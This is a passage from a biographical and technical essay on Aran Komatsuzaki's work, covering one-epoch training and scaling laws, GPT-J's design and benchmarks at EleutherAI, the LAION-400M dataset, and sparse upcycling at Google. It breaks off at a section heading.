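# Aran Komatsuzaki: career and research from Georgia Tech to EleutherAI, Google and after

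## Georgia Tech and the first papers on training language models, to 2020

Aran Komatsuzaki is a machine learning researcher. He wrote an early paper on how to scale language models, later proposed and co-authored GPT-J, a language model whose weights anyone can download, and is now best known for sharing new AI papers on X. He did much of his research as a doctoral student at the Georgia Institute of Technology in Atlanta.

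Komatsuzaki was a machine learning PhD student in Georgia Tech's School of Mathematics, advised by Heinrich Matzinger of the same school, according to the university's public notice of his thesis defence, *PhD Defense by Aran Komatsuzaki* (2023). The notice doesn't give a start date or an earlier degree. A paper he posted in November 2018 lists his address as the School of Mathematics, so he was there by about the end of that year.

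### The basic terms

A language model is a program that learns to predict the next token in a text, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each position, the model gives every possible next token a probability. Its error, or loss, is the average of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Nearly all the models in these papers are Transformers, networks whose layers alternate between attention, which combines information from different positions in the text, and feedforward computation, which works on each position separately. Training adjusts the network's numerical parameters after each small batch of text. Each adjustment is an iteration, and one complete pass through the training data is an epoch.

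Compute is the amount of calculation a training run takes. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, put it at about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so training a model with P parameters on T tokens takes roughly 6PT operations. With a fixed amount of compute, doubling the model's size therefore halves the amount of text it can be trained on. A scaling law is a formula for how the loss falls as model size, data or compute grows, and researchers can use it to work out the best way to divide compute between model size and training text.

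### A first paper on compression

In *Extractive Summary as Discrete Latent Variables*, Komatsuzaki (2018) asked which few words of a sentence best help a model predict the rest. He had in mind text-generation systems that first produce a short outline and then expand it. Such systems normally need human-written summaries for training, and he wanted an automatic substitute.

He gave a Transformer seven words from each sentence of a news dataset and measured its loss on the whole sentence. The loss was 3.84 without any hint and 3.08 with a learned code from VQ-VAE, then a leading method for compressing data into discrete symbols. It fell to 2.32 with the seven words that were hardest for a second, bidirectional language model to predict, and to 2.36 with words chosen by tf-idf, a classical score that favours words frequent in one text and rare elsewhere. Part of the gain is trivial because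 the model can copy the seven words, so the first seven words of the sentence are a fairer baseline. They gave a loss of 2.71, which is still higher than with either set of keywords. He did not test whether such outlines lead to better generated text.

The same paper cites a 2017 finding by Hestness and colleagues that each doubling of the data, with a model enlarged to match, cut perplexity (the exponential of the loss) by 4.5 percent, with no sign of levelling off. Komatsuzaki remarked that billions of words were easy to collect from the internet, and his next paper considered how to use them.

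### One Epoch Is All You Need

In 2019 developers usually trained a language model for many epochs, or passes over the same modest dataset. Komatsuzaki's *One Epoch Is All You Need* (2019) lists 100 epochs for OpenAI's first GPT, 40 for Google's BERT, 10 for Mesh Transformer, 70 to 120 for Sparse Transformer, and either 20 or 100 for GPT-2, whose developers had not reported the number. Repetition is reasonable in supervised learning, where labelled examples are scarce. Plain text needs no labels and is abundant on the web, whereas training the best text generators already cost tens of thousands of dollars.

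In June 2019, he proposed using the same compute to train on fresh text. The developer first enlarges the dataset until no sample repeats during the planned number of iterations, and then removes all regularization. Next, the developer adjusts model size and training length, keeping their product constant, until the run has about five tokens for each parameter.

Regularization refers to measures against overfitting, which happens when a model learns peculiarities of its training text that do not recur elsewhere. One such measure is dropout, which switches off a random share of the network's units at each iteration. Komatsuzaki argued for removing it when a model makes only one pass over its data. Training for E epochs, he reasoned, is roughly like making one pass over a shuffled dataset containing E copies of each text, which has 1/E the variety of an equally large dataset without repeats.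 With a single pass, every batch is new to the model, so the loss on recent batches already measures performance on unseen text, and there is no gap between training and test loss for regularization to close. In his runs, dropout raised the loss and slowed training.

He tested this by training six-layer Transformers on the One Billion Word Benchmark, a set of 28 million sentences from news articles, using a single graphics processor. He compared training for one epoch with training for ten, each with and without dropout, at three network widths.

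At the middle width, 512, the model had 45 million parameters, and each batch held 256 sentences averaging 27 words, or about 6,900 tokens. The conventional run made ten passes over 45 million tokens, at 6,500 iterations per pass, for 65,000 iterations in all. The new run also had 65,000 iterations but used each of its 450 million tokens only once. It matched the conventional run's best loss after 20,000 iterations, and dividing 65,000 by 20,000 gives the speedup of about 3.3 that he reported. By then it had processed about 138 million tokens, roughly three times the conventional run's dataset.

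| Width | Parameters | Speedup over 5 epochs | Speedup over 10 epochs | Further speedup from changing width to 512 | Combined (10 epochs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 18 million | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 5.1 |
| 512 | 45 million | 1.8 | 3.3 | none | 3.3 |
| 1024 | 128 million | 2.6 | 3.3 | 1.3 | 4.3 |

The gain is larger when fresh text replaces more repetitions, and it is smallest for the smallest model, which has too few parameters to overfit much.

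The rule of five tokens per parameter rests on thinner evidence, because it comes from two crossings among the loss curves of three small models. Komatsuzaki plotted a curve for each width, shifted the curves to allow for the different compute per iteration, and looked for the points where they crossed. Width 512 made the best use of compute between 12,000 and 84,000 iterations, which is 1.8 to 12.9 tokens per parameter. Width 256 was best up to 11.5 tokens per parameter, and width 1024 from 1.5 upwards. These ranges overlap between 1.8 and 11.5, and the geometric mean of those limits is about 4.6, which he rounded to 5.

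The ratio of five tokens per parameter does give a usable answer for the budget in the example. With that compute, the 45-million-parameter model gets 10 tokens per parameter, which is proportionally much closer to five than the larger model's 1.2 or the smaller model's 62. Komatsuzaki also guessed that the cost of training models like BERT and GPT-2 could fall "maybe even by the factor of 10", because they had used many more epochs than his test runs and far more than five tokens per parameter. He was extrapolating, and he asked others to check the estimate at larger scale.

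### The rule against later scaling laws

Seven months later Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, published a much larger study, with models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. They noted "some parallels" with his paper, including learning curves that follow a power law, in which each doubling of training length divides the loss by the same factor. But they disagreed with him on how to split compute, finding that the best model size grew as compute to the power 0.73 and the data only as compute to the power 0.27. A tenfold increase in budget called for a model more than five times as large but less than twice as much text. Under this law, the best ratio of tokens to parameters falls as budgets rise, rather than staying fixed.

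Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, overturned that split. They trained over 400 models, the largest with more than 16 billion parameters, and estimated the best allocation in three ways. All three estimates had model size and training data growing with compute at nearly equal rates, with exponents between 0.46 and 0.54. They attributed the earlier result partly to a fixed-length learning-rate schedule, which had made short runs look worse than necessary. To test their law directly, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter. The older model Gopher had used the same compute budget for 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, or about one per parameter. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a large range of tasks.

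A short derivation shows why equal growth means a fixed ratio. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the loss as

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of tokens, E the loss that no model can get below, and the other letters are fitted constants. Compute C fixes D at C/6N. Substituting this and setting the derivative to zero gives αA/N^α = βB/D^β. If α and β are equal, then D/N = (B/A)^(1/α), whatever the budget. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) supplies values that reproduce Chinchilla's ratio: with α near 0.35 and B about 2.85 times A, the formula yields 20.

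Komatsuzaki's rule already had this form in 2019, and later evidence supports it over the 2020 law. In his dissertation, *Improving Foundation Models* (2023), he says that his paper was the first to propose compute-optimal scaling, and that the 2022 result from Hoffmann and colleagues validates the idea of an optimal ratio. The first claim is plausible for language models, since Hestness and colleagues had related loss to data and model size but had not traded size against training length on a fixed budget. The second claim is slightly overstated. Komatsuzaki's three models spanned only a sevenfold range in size, so he assumed that the ratio stays constant at large scale, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues showed that it does. They do not mention his paper in their discussion of related work.

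The ratio of tokens to parameters changed from 5 to 20, partly because the units differ. He counted whole words as tokens and included the vocabulary tables among the parameters. The six layers of his middle model hold only about 19 million of its 45 million parameters, by the formula in Kaplan and colleagues. Five words per parameter is therefore about twelve words per parameter outside the tables. Kaplan's dataset has 1.4 tokens per word, so that is roughly 17 of the smaller tokens now in use. The result is close to 20 partly by luck, because his original range was wide and the conversion varies a lot between his three models.

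The best ratio of tokens to parameters is also not always 20. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, cites work in which better data lowered it. Many developers now deliberately ignore the optimum. *More Compute Is What You Need* (2024) notes that recent models, particularly Llama 3, trained on about ten times more tokens than the Chinchilla law prescribes and performed very well. Training a small model for longer wastes some compute, but the model then takes less compute to run, which the 2019 rule doesn't take into account. Komatsuzaki offered GPT-2's ratio of 106 tokens per parameter as a sign of inefficiency, but that ratio would look modest today.

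His advice to train for one epoch held up better than the number he proposed. Hoffmann and colleagues followed the same reasoning as the 2019 paper, treating the training loss as an unbiased estimate of the test loss because they used fewer tokens than their corpus contained. *Updates on 2022/12/31* (2022), an informal research log, described single-epoch training as the default for very large runs and added that a handful of epochs did no harm.

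Kaplan and colleagues give firmer evidence for that last point. Their standard run of 250,000 iterations, at half a million tokens each, went over a dataset of about 22 billion tokens nearly six times. With light dropout, they saw overfitting only in the largest models. So the limit of one epoch was stricter than necessary, at least when the dataset is large for the model.

This matters once fresh text runs short. Ethan Caballero, a master's student at the Montreal institute Mila who worked on scaling laws, discussed the limit on available text in a 2022 podcast, The Inside View's *Ethan Caballero On Why Scale is All You Need*. He cited Jared Kaplan's estimate that the best-equipped organization could gather between 500 billion and 10 trillion tokens. Developers have since passed that ceiling, but the supply is still finite, and at 20 tokens per parameter, 10 trillion tokens are only enough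 for a model with 500 billion parameters. The 2019 paper offers little for this situation beyond an idea in an appendix, where Komatsuzaki sketched a form of dropout that starts at zero and rises with each repetition, for cases where data is limited and pretraining does not help. He didn't test it because he thought such cases were very rare.

### Influence on Ethan Caballero

In the same conversation, Caballero credited Komatsuzaki with drawing him into the subject. He said he had known of the 2017 paper by Hestness and colleagues since it appeared but had stopped paying attention to it. In 2019 Komatsuzaki told him that "this is the thing" and that it would take over everything. Caballero dated his change of mind to about the middle of that year, and said that talking with Komatsuzaki let him catch on a little before OpenAI's scaling laws made the topic popular. He was recalling this about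 three years later, but the date fits the publication of the one-epoch paper in June 2019.

### The case for retrieval

By September 2020 Komatsuzaki listed two affiliations, Georgia Tech and EleutherAI, where he later worked on GPT-J. In *Current Limitations of Language Models* (2020), he reviewed the main ways of getting more performance from a given amount of compute and argued that most of them left a gap that only retrieval could fill. A model with retrieval looks up relevant passages in its training data or earlier in the same text and uses them to make predictions.

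He argues that each alternative has limits. Models such as BERT and T5, which use the text on both sides of a gap, do well at translation and summarization, where the input largely determines the output. But they need a suitable fine-tuning dataset for each task, and often none is available. Forms of attention that need less computation allow longer inputs, but the average web page in GPT-2's training data had only about 1,000 tokens, and a longer window does not help to predict the first 1,000. Recurrence, which carries a summary of earlier text forward, does not help with those tokens either.

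He viewed mixture of experts more favorably. This design sends each token through only a few of many parallel sub-networks, which adds parameters without a matching rise in compute. The extra parameters do improve the prediction of early tokens. But on some tasks, much smaller models with retrieval outperformed large ones without it, so he concluded that developers should combine mixture of experts with retrieval.

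At the end of the paper, Komatsuzaki proposed adapting MARGE, a model from the same year, to ordinary left-to-right prediction. MARGE learns to find related passages and to predict one from the others, training the search and the language model together. Komatsuzaki's system would cut a text into segments much shorter than MARGE's 512 tokens, use the latest segment to retrieve its nearest neighbours from the whole dataset and from earlier in the text, predict the next segment with their help, and repeat. He called the design speculation and did not test it. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues noted that a different retrieval system had increased the number of tokens a model sees in training about tenfold. They took this as a sign that performance may depend more on data than researchers had thought.

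## EleutherAI and GPT-J, 2020 to 2021

EleutherAI, the second affiliation on Komatsuzaki's September 2020 paper, was then about two months old. It was a group of volunteers on the chat service Discord who wanted to build an open copy of GPT-3, the 175-billion-parameter language model OpenAI had released in May 2020. OpenAI kept the weights to itself, so outsiders could use the model only through an online interface, and only with OpenAI's approval.

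### A Discord server for copying GPT-3

Connor Leahy, one of EleutherAI's founders, recounts its start in the transcript of *Episode 3* of the Open Source Initiative's podcast. Stuck at home in the pandemic, he saw a paper on training very large models and suggested on a machine learning server that it would be fun to try. Someone replied, "This, but unironically." Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao founded their own server in July 2020, according to the current history on EleutherAI's website. They first named it LibreAI, then renamed it EleutherAI, from the Greek word for liberty.

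Leahy still had free access to Google's TPUs, chips designed for neural networks, from an earlier project on GPT-2. EleutherAI's members used them to build GPT-Neo, their first family of models, while struggling with Mesh TensorFlow, a Google library for splitting a model across many chips (EleutherAI's history of its first year, 2021).

They also needed training text, because OpenAI had not released its own. Over several months they assembled the Pile, about 800 gigabytes of mostly English text, and posted the paper describing it on New Year's Day 2021. As Komatsuzaki explains in his dissertation, the Pile combines 22 smaller datasets, 14 of them new, and includes program code from GitHub. They removed duplicates and left out some candidate datasets, such as the US Congressional Record, because of racist content. They did not filter the remaining documents for bias or profanity, but they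 measured both and published the results.

In March 2021 the group released GPT-Neo models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters. It had kept them on its hard drives for months because members thought of them as practice. The group planned to run its next model, GPT-NeoX, on graphics processors from the cloud company CoreWeave, but a global chip shortage delayed the hardware, and in the meantime the group had spare TPUs.

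EleutherAI's histories do not give the date Komatsuzaki joined, but the founding date and his September paper place it within roughly the first two months. According to Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022), in *EleutherAI*, the group had no official membership and people simply described themselves as members. Their reference list does not credit him as one of the Pile's twelve authors, or as an author on the group's testing toolkit or GPT-NeoX-20B. His main contribution in this period was GPT-J. In 2022, after many leading members had left, Stella Biderman persuaded him to organize a project on the server to improve Google's T5 model.

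### Who did what on GPT-J

EleutherAI's history of its first year describes GPT-J as a collective decision to use the spare TPUs for a larger model. In the June 2021 blog post announcing the model, Komatsuzaki wrote that he had proposed the project, designed the high-level plan and the configurations, written the post and advised Ben Wang. He credited Wang with writing the code and the demonstration notebook, building part of the online interface and running the experiments.

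The code repository's README, reproduced in ecosyste.ms' *mesh-transformer-jax*, describes a smaller role for him. It thanks him "for advice with experiment design and writing the blog posts", in an alphabetical list with four other helpers. The same words appear in Hugging Face's *GPT-J 6B*, the model's page on a site for sharing models. But the citations on both pages credit the model to Wang and Komatsuzaki, and the code to Wang alone.

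The two statements mostly fit together. Wang made 100 of the repository's 142 recorded changes, and Komatsuzaki is not listed among the other contributors, as one would expect if he planned and advised while Wang programmed. It is unclear whether Komatsuzaki chose the configurations or only advised on them. Only Komatsuzaki says that he proposed the project, but Wang linked to the post when announcing the release on Discord, so he presumably knew of the credits and did not object.

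In the dissertation, Komatsuzaki describes GPT-J as the work of only two contributors, which is fair for the design and the training run. The two also relied on the Pile, Google's chips and several people who helped with debugging, the web demo and testing.

One of those people was Leo Gao, who ran the zero-shot tests on the models in GPT-J's comparison table. In these tests, a model gets no examples of the task. There is little sign that he and Komatsuzaki worked together more closely. The index of computer science publications dblp doesn't list Gao as a co-author on any of Komatsuzaki's papers from 2021 to 2023. Gao did work with Wang on EleutherAI's testing toolkit, and both later joined OpenAI.

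### The design

GPT-J has 6.05 billion parameters and 28 layers, and it represents each token as a vector of 4,096 numbers. In each layer, attention uses four 4,096 × 4,096 matrices, and the feedforward block uses two 4,096 × 16,384 matrices. Together these matrices have 12 × 4,096², or about 201 million, parameters per layer and 5.64 billion across all 28 layers. Nearly all the remaining parameters are in two vocabulary tables of about 206 million each, one for converting tokens to vectors and one for predicting the next token.

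Komatsuzaki and Wang modeled GPT-J closely on the 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 and made a few changes, mainly for speed. The first was to use larger attention heads. Each layer runs attention several times in parallel, and each run, or head, works on its own slice of the vector. GPT-J has 16 heads per layer with 256 dimensions each, twice the size of the heads in the comparable GPT-3. At the same model width, doubling the head size halves the number of heads, so each layer computes half as many tables of attention weights, while the matrix multiplications require the same amount of computation. Komatsuzaki reported a noticeable gain in speed and very little loss of quality.

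They did not use the forms of attention that he had reviewed in 2020 that need less computation, because he judged that these would not speed up a model of this size much. A rough calculation supports his judgment. GPT-J processes at most 2,048 tokens at a time, and comparing them with one another takes only about 8 percent of a layer's multiplications.

The model also needs to know the order of the tokens. For this it uses rotary position encoding, a method that other researchers had published in April 2021. Before a head compares two tokens, it rotates their vectors, two coordinates at a time, by an angle proportional to each token's position. Let q be such a pair of coordinates for the token at position m, k the pair for the token at position n, and R(a) a rotation by the angle a. The comparison is then

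(R(mθ)q) · (R(nθ)k) = q · R((n − m)θ)k

where θ is a fixed angle for that pair. The absolute positions drop out and only the distance n − m remains. GPT-J rotates 64 of the 256 dimensions in each head and leaves the others alone. Komatsuzaki credited the method with slightly better performance.

The change that other developers later copied is the arrangement of the layer. In a standard Transformer layer with input x and output z, the feedforward block has to wait for attention to finish:

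y = x + Attention(LN(x))
z = y + Feedforward(LN(y))

LN stands for layer normalization, which rescales a vector to a standard range. GPT-J runs the two blocks in parallel on the same input:

z = x + Attention(LN(x)) + Feedforward(LN(x))

GPT-J runs the attention and feedforward blocks of each layer in parallel, which reduces communication between processors. Wang's code splits each large matrix among several processors, so at the end of a block each one holds only part of the result, and they have to exchange and add up the parts before continuing. A standard layer needs two such exchanges in the forward pass. GPT-J needs only one because the processors can add up the results of both blocks together, which reduces the total for the model from 56 exchanges to 28. However, the feedforward block can't use the attention block's output until the next layer.

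Komatsuzaki came to rate this idea more highly. In the release post, it was one of two "minor architectural improvements". In the dissertation, he names it the GPT-J residual connection and says that it raised throughput by 30 percent, which allowed training on 400 billion tokens instead of GPT-3's 300 billion for a comparable compute budget. He reports no experiment directly comparing the two arrangements. The budgets are also only roughly comparable, since training took about 1.5 × 10²² operations for GPT-J and about 1.2 × 10²² for the 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3.

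### Training time and speed

Wang trained the model on a TPU v3-256 pod, a cluster of Google's chips that processed 151,000 tokens a second. At that rate, training on 400 billion tokens would take about 31 days. Komatsuzaki reported roughly five weeks. He does not explain the difference, but interruptions and saving and testing the model could easily add four days to a run of this length.

On the same hardware, the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo had trained at 148,000 tokens a second, so GPT-J was slightly faster with more than twice the parameters. Its parameters multiplied by tokens per second come to about 2.3 times GPT-Neo's, in line with the efficiency gain of roughly 125 percent in the release post. Wang had also replaced Mesh TensorFlow with new code in JAX, another Google library, when the design changed, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from the parallel layers.

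Komatsuzaki put the pod's theoretical maximum at 13.4 petaflops (13.4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second). By the usual count of six operations per parameter per token, training GPT-J used 5.4 petaflops, or 40 percent of that maximum. The figure rises to about 60 percent if the count also includes attention's comparisons between positions and the intermediate results that the code recomputed to save memory.

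The run covered the Pile, which holds some 300 billion tokens, about 1.3 times, close to the single epoch that Komatsuzaki had recommended in 2019. However, it used about 66 tokens per parameter, far more than the five he had proposed. At the later Chinchilla ratio of 20, the same compute would have trained an 11-billion-parameter model on about 220 billion tokens. But GPT-J's smaller size lets it fit in the memory of many common graphics processors, which Komatsuzaki counts among the reasons for its wide use.

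The batch size in Komatsuzaki's dissertation does not match the other records. He gives it as 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or about 2 million tokens per step. Hugging Face's page lists 402 billion tokens over 383,500 steps, or about 1 million per step, so the dissertation's figure is probably a mistake.

### Results beside GPT-3's

The release table covers four standard tests. The model must predict the last word of a passage in LAMBADA, choose the option that fits a blank in a sentence in Winogrande, pick the most plausible continuation of a scene in HellaSwag, and pick the better of two answers to a question about everyday physical objects in PIQA. The figures below are percentages of correct answers. The release table lists 25 percent for random guessing on PIQA, but it should be 50 because each question has two answers.

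| Model | LAMBADA | Winogrande | HellaSwag | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | about 0 | 50 | 25 | 50 |
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion | 51.2 | 59.4 | 50.9 | 70.8 |
| GPT-Neo, 2.7 billion | 62.2 | 56.5 | 55.8 | 73.0 |
| GPT-3, 2.7 billion | 67.1 | 62.3 | 62.8 | 75.6 |
| GPT-J, 6 billion | 69.7 | 65.3 | 66.1 | 76.5 |
| GPT-3, 6.7 billion | 70.3 | 64.5 | 67.4 | 78.0 |
| GPT-3 Curie | 69.3 | 65.6 | 68.5 | 77.9 |
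| GPT-3, 175 billion | 76.2 | 70.2 | 78.9 | 81.0 |

GPT-J trailed the 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 by less than one point on average, so Komatsuzaki could claim rough parity between them. GPT-Neo trailed the GPT-3 model of its own size by about five points. The full GPT-3 remained well ahead of GPT-J, by almost 13 points on HellaSwag.

Small differences in the table mean little because the scores come from different sources. OpenAI reported the scores for the GPT-3 models with a stated size, while EleutherAI used its own toolkit to test GPT-J and, through OpenAI's interface, Curie. Curie is therefore the cleaner comparison, though the table doesn't list its training compute. EleutherAI later found that the testing method can matter a lot. In a history of its second year, it reports that on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, scoring the text of each answer instead of its letter raised results about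 as much as going from 6.7 to 175 billion parameters.

Test questions may also have leaked into the training data. OpenAI had failed to remove some of them from GPT-3's training text, and the Pile's compilers had not checked it against any tests. Both models' scores could therefore be too high, and the table does not show which gained more.

In his dissertation, Komatsuzaki also reports that GPT-J clearly beat GPT-Neo on HumanEval, a set of 164 handwritten programming problems. He attributes GPT-J's coding ability to the GitHub code in the Pile and calls the model the best at coding when it came out. OpenAI's Codex, which specialized in code, was not yet available.

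He openly discussed the model's mistakes in his release post. It solved a series of additions and subtractions correctly, but when he asked it to prove that every cyclic group is abelian, it wrote a proof that assumed the group was abelian. In a list of facts about geese, it wrote that they can fly at 1,000 miles per hour.

### Rank, reception and the reasons for release

Komatsuzaki called GPT-J the best publicly available Transformer language model in zero-shot performance, and InfoQ (2021) repeated the claim in its news report. EleutherAI's *GPT-J* describes the model as the largest public model of the GPT-3 type at its release. An 11-billion-parameter version of Megatron-LM was already public, but Phang and colleagues exclude it because it did worse than much smaller models. Komatsuzaki also described GPT-J as the first open replication of a GPT-3 model, which is true only if replications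 without similar performance are excluded, since GPT-Neo came out earlier.

A 13-billion-parameter model from the FairSeq project overtook GPT-J as the largest open model before EleutherAI released the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX-20B in February 2022. By the end of that year, GPT-NeoX-20B was tied for sixth largest, and the largest open model was as big as the original GPT-3. As large open models became easier to get, EleutherAI broadened its focus from releasing them to studying them.

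Jack Clark (2021), in *The scaling will continue until performance saturates*, an issue of the newsletter Import AI, saw the release of GPT-J as a sign of a world with many independent AI developers. He found it mysterious that Google was providing compute for copies of GPT-3 without really acknowledging it, and wondered whether the company wanted such models to spread. According to the project's acknowledgements, the chips came through the TPU Research Cloud, Google's programme of free computing for researchers, and the Cloud TPU team gave the developers early access to a new version of its service. That team evidently knew about the project, but this doesn't show that Google had a policy on open language models.

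Clark noted that EleutherAI had at least explained its position. Its *Why Release a Large Language Model* argues that several well-funded organizations already had comparable models, and that the most dangerous 1 percent of actors would probably cause more than 99 percent of the damage. It concludes that, since nobody could keep the technology from those actors, the best response was to let everyone else study it. Leahy had made a related argument in VentureBeat's *Meet the people trying to replicate and open-source OpenAI's GPT-3*, saying that convincing machine-written text would become cheap anyway and that open models would let academics and others with few resources study safety and bias.

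The argument is strongest for governments and large companies, which could train such a model themselves. It is weaker for spammers and others who could not, because a free download gives them something new. How much this matters depends on the 99 percent figure, which was EleutherAI's guess about how harm is distributed.

### Later use

GPT-NeoX-20B reused most of GPT-J's design, including the parallel layers, and Wang was one of its authors. According to the dissertation, Google also used parallel layers in PaLM, its 540-billion-parameter model of 2022, because they were efficient. Researchers chose GPT-J when they needed a strong model whose weights they could change. A Stanford group, for example, used it to test MEND, which corrects a single wrong or outdated answer in a trained model by making a small, targeted change to its parameters.

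In March 2023 the software company Databricks turned GPT-J into Dolly, a model that follows instructions. It trained GPT-J further on 52,000 examples that Stanford researchers had compiled for their own model, Alpaca. This took only 30 minutes on one machine. In *24th March 2023*, the programmer Simon Willison (2023) wrote that the training made a model that had been very hard to interact with feel much more like ChatGPT, but he regretted the licence restrictions on the examples. Komatsuzaki presents Dolly as a competitor to ChatGPT and as evidence that GPT-J was still strong after two years. But Databricks had added the ability to follow instructions, and it argued that good training examples could bring this out even in an old, small model.

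Wang released GPT-J's weights under Apache 2.0, which permits commercial use. In *GPT4All-J*, Anand, Nussbaum and colleagues (2023) rebuilt their chatbot on GPT-J instead of Meta's newer LLaMA, which had a more restrictive licence, so that they could release it under Apache terms too.

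## LAION, Google and the completed doctorate, 2021 to 2023

GPT-J gave outsiders a fairly strong text model in 2021, but they still lacked the data to train models that connect text with images. OpenAI's CLIP, released early that year, turns an image and a text into two vectors that point in similar directions when the text fits the image. OpenAI's DALL-E generates pictures from descriptions. OpenAI trained both on hundreds of millions of captioned images, which it kept private. Komatsuzaki joined LAION, a community group that built a public substitute for this data.

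### LAION-400M

Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues (2021) built *LAION-400M* from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Web authors often attach a short description, known as alt-text, to an image for screen readers and for browsers that can't display the picture. The group collected images with alt-text and discarded duplicates, texts under five characters and image files under 5 kilobytes.

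Much of what remains after such a search is useless, because alt-text often has little to do with the picture. The group therefore ran every pair through CLIP and computed the cosine similarity of the two vectors u and v:

similarity = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

They dropped every pair that scored below 0.3, a cut-off they chose by inspecting samples, which left about 413 million pairs. LAION published the links, captions and CLIP vectors rather than the pictures, along with a tool that could download 100 million images in 20 hours on one machine.

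The dataset was meant to let anyone train models like CLIP and DALL-E from scratch. The 2021 paper reports only a small test of this, in which an open copy of DALL-E, trained on 7.2 million of the pairs with a single consumer graphics card, produced recognizable pictures. A year later, *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) provided better evidence, reporting that CLIP models trained on LAION-400M matched or nearly matched OpenAI's. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) describes the LAION datasets as the most common choice for reproducing CLIP. The filter keeps only the pairs that OpenAI's model rates as a good match, so the dataset inherits that model's errors.

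Komatsuzaki is the last of the paper's nine authors, and the paper does not specify each author's contribution. The evidence for the size of his role is his own dissertation, in which he claims "substantial contributions" to the dataset.

The LAION-5B paper does not list Komatsuzaki among its 16 authors, although his dissertation says that "we" later expanded LAION-400M into this larger dataset of 5.85 billion pairs. The dissertation also lists the image generators Imagen and Stable Diffusion as products of LAION-400M. That fits Imagen, but Schuhmann and colleagues trace Stable Diffusion to parts of LAION-5B. The compilers of LAION-5B had tried to screen it for illegal content, but in December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that it contained links to child sexual abuse images. LAION withdrew the dataset and released a cleaned version in August 2024.

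### An internship at Google

Komatsuzaki was an intern at Google Research when he did the work for *Sparse Upcycling* (Komatsuzaki, Lee-Thorp and colleagues, 2022), according to a footnote in the paper. He is the first author, and all his co-authors were employed at Google Research. The paper gives no dates for the internship, but it appeared in December 2022, so he had probably done most of the work by then.

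For this project, he returned to mixture of experts, the design he had favored in his 2020 review. These sparse models take a lot of compute to train from scratch, while many ordinary, or dense, models are already available. He and his colleagues looked for a way to turn a dense model into a sparse one with little compute.

### How upcycling works

The developer takes a trained Transformer and replaces half of its feedforward layers with groups of experts, usually 32 per layer. Each expert starts as a copy of the layer it replaces. The attention layers, the remaining feedforward layers and the vocabulary tables carry over unchanged. The only new part is the router, a small, randomly initialized network that assigns tokens to experts. Training then resumes with the old settings, including the dense run's final learning rate.

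The team used Expert Choice routing, in which each expert picks its tokens, for most of the network. With n tokens and E experts, each expert takes the C × n/E tokens with the highest router probabilities for that expert. With the team's usual C = 2, a token goes through two experts on average, but some go through more and some through none. T5's decoder can't work this way because it writes the output one token at a time, and an expert would have to compare tokens that don't exist yet. In the decoder, the router instead sends each token to the two experts with the highest probabilities for that token.

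The copies explain why this is a better start than random weights. If the router gives the chosen experts the weights wᵢ, the output for a token x is

Σ wᵢ eᵢ(x) = (Σ wᵢ) × FFN(x)

because every expert eᵢ still computes the same function as the old feedforward layer, FFN. If the weights add up to 1, the output equals that of the dense model, whichever experts the untrained router picks. As training continues, different tokens reach different experts, and the copies drift apart.

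The same formula accounts for much of the initial dip in performance. The weights of the chosen experts usually add up to less than 1, which shrinks the layer's output. For example, a token with weights of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 gets only 60 percent of its former signal, and a token that no expert picks gets nothing from the layer. Rescaling the weights to add up to 1 reduced the dip and helped the vision models, but it slightly hurt the language models, which scored 78.8 instead of 79.3 on the SuperGLUE tests of language understanding. The dip was also larger when the team used more experts or converted the lowest layers.

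### Results on T5 and Vision Transformers

The team tested the method on T5 and on Vision Transformers, which cut an image into patches and treat them as tokens. Upcycling increased the biggest T5 from 2.85 billion to 26.26 billion parameters and a vision model from 100 million to 978 million. Almost all of the 878 million parameters added to the vision model come from 31 extra copies of each of six feedforward layers, at about 4.7 million parameters per copy.

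Komatsuzaki and colleagues mostly used between 20 and 100 percent of the original training compute to continue training the upcycled models. They mainly compared this with continuing to train the dense model for the same time. To gain one percentage point on an image recognition test with ten examples per class, the dense vision model needed 58 percent more training, while the upcycled one needed 13 percent. The two smaller upcycled T5 models beat their dense counterparts by 1.5 to 2 points on SuperGLUE after about 50 percent extra training. Upcycling also did better than enlarging the dense model by duplicating whole layers.

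The smallest T5 had stopped improving before the experiment began, so continued dense training was a weak baseline there. But the team also upcycled a vision model at several stages of its dense training and found similar gains each time. The comparisons are based on training time, so they include the extra time needed to send tokens through two experts, but not the memory needed to store about nine times as many parameters when the model is in use.

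Whether upcycling beats training a sparse model from scratch depends on whether the compute used to train the dense model is counted. If it is not, upcycling stays ahead for a long time. The sparse language model trained from scratch needed about 120 percent of the dense model's original compute budget to catch up. A table in the dissertation allows a comparison that includes the dense model's training, for a vision model. All versions of the vision model listed below use about the same compute per epoch, and the scores are percentages of correct answers.

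| Training | Google's own image set | ImageNet, 10 examples per class |
|---|---|---|
| 7 dense epochs, then 7 more dense | 49.60 | 73.59 |
| 7 dense epochs, then 7 upcycled | 51.91 | 74.04 |
| 7 sparse epochs from scratch | 50.42 | 72.95 |
| 14 sparse epochs from scratch | 54.84 | 75.02 |

With 14 epochs in total, training a sparse model from scratch works clearly better than upcycling. Upcycling is worth doing only when a dense model already exists.

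### When upcycling pays

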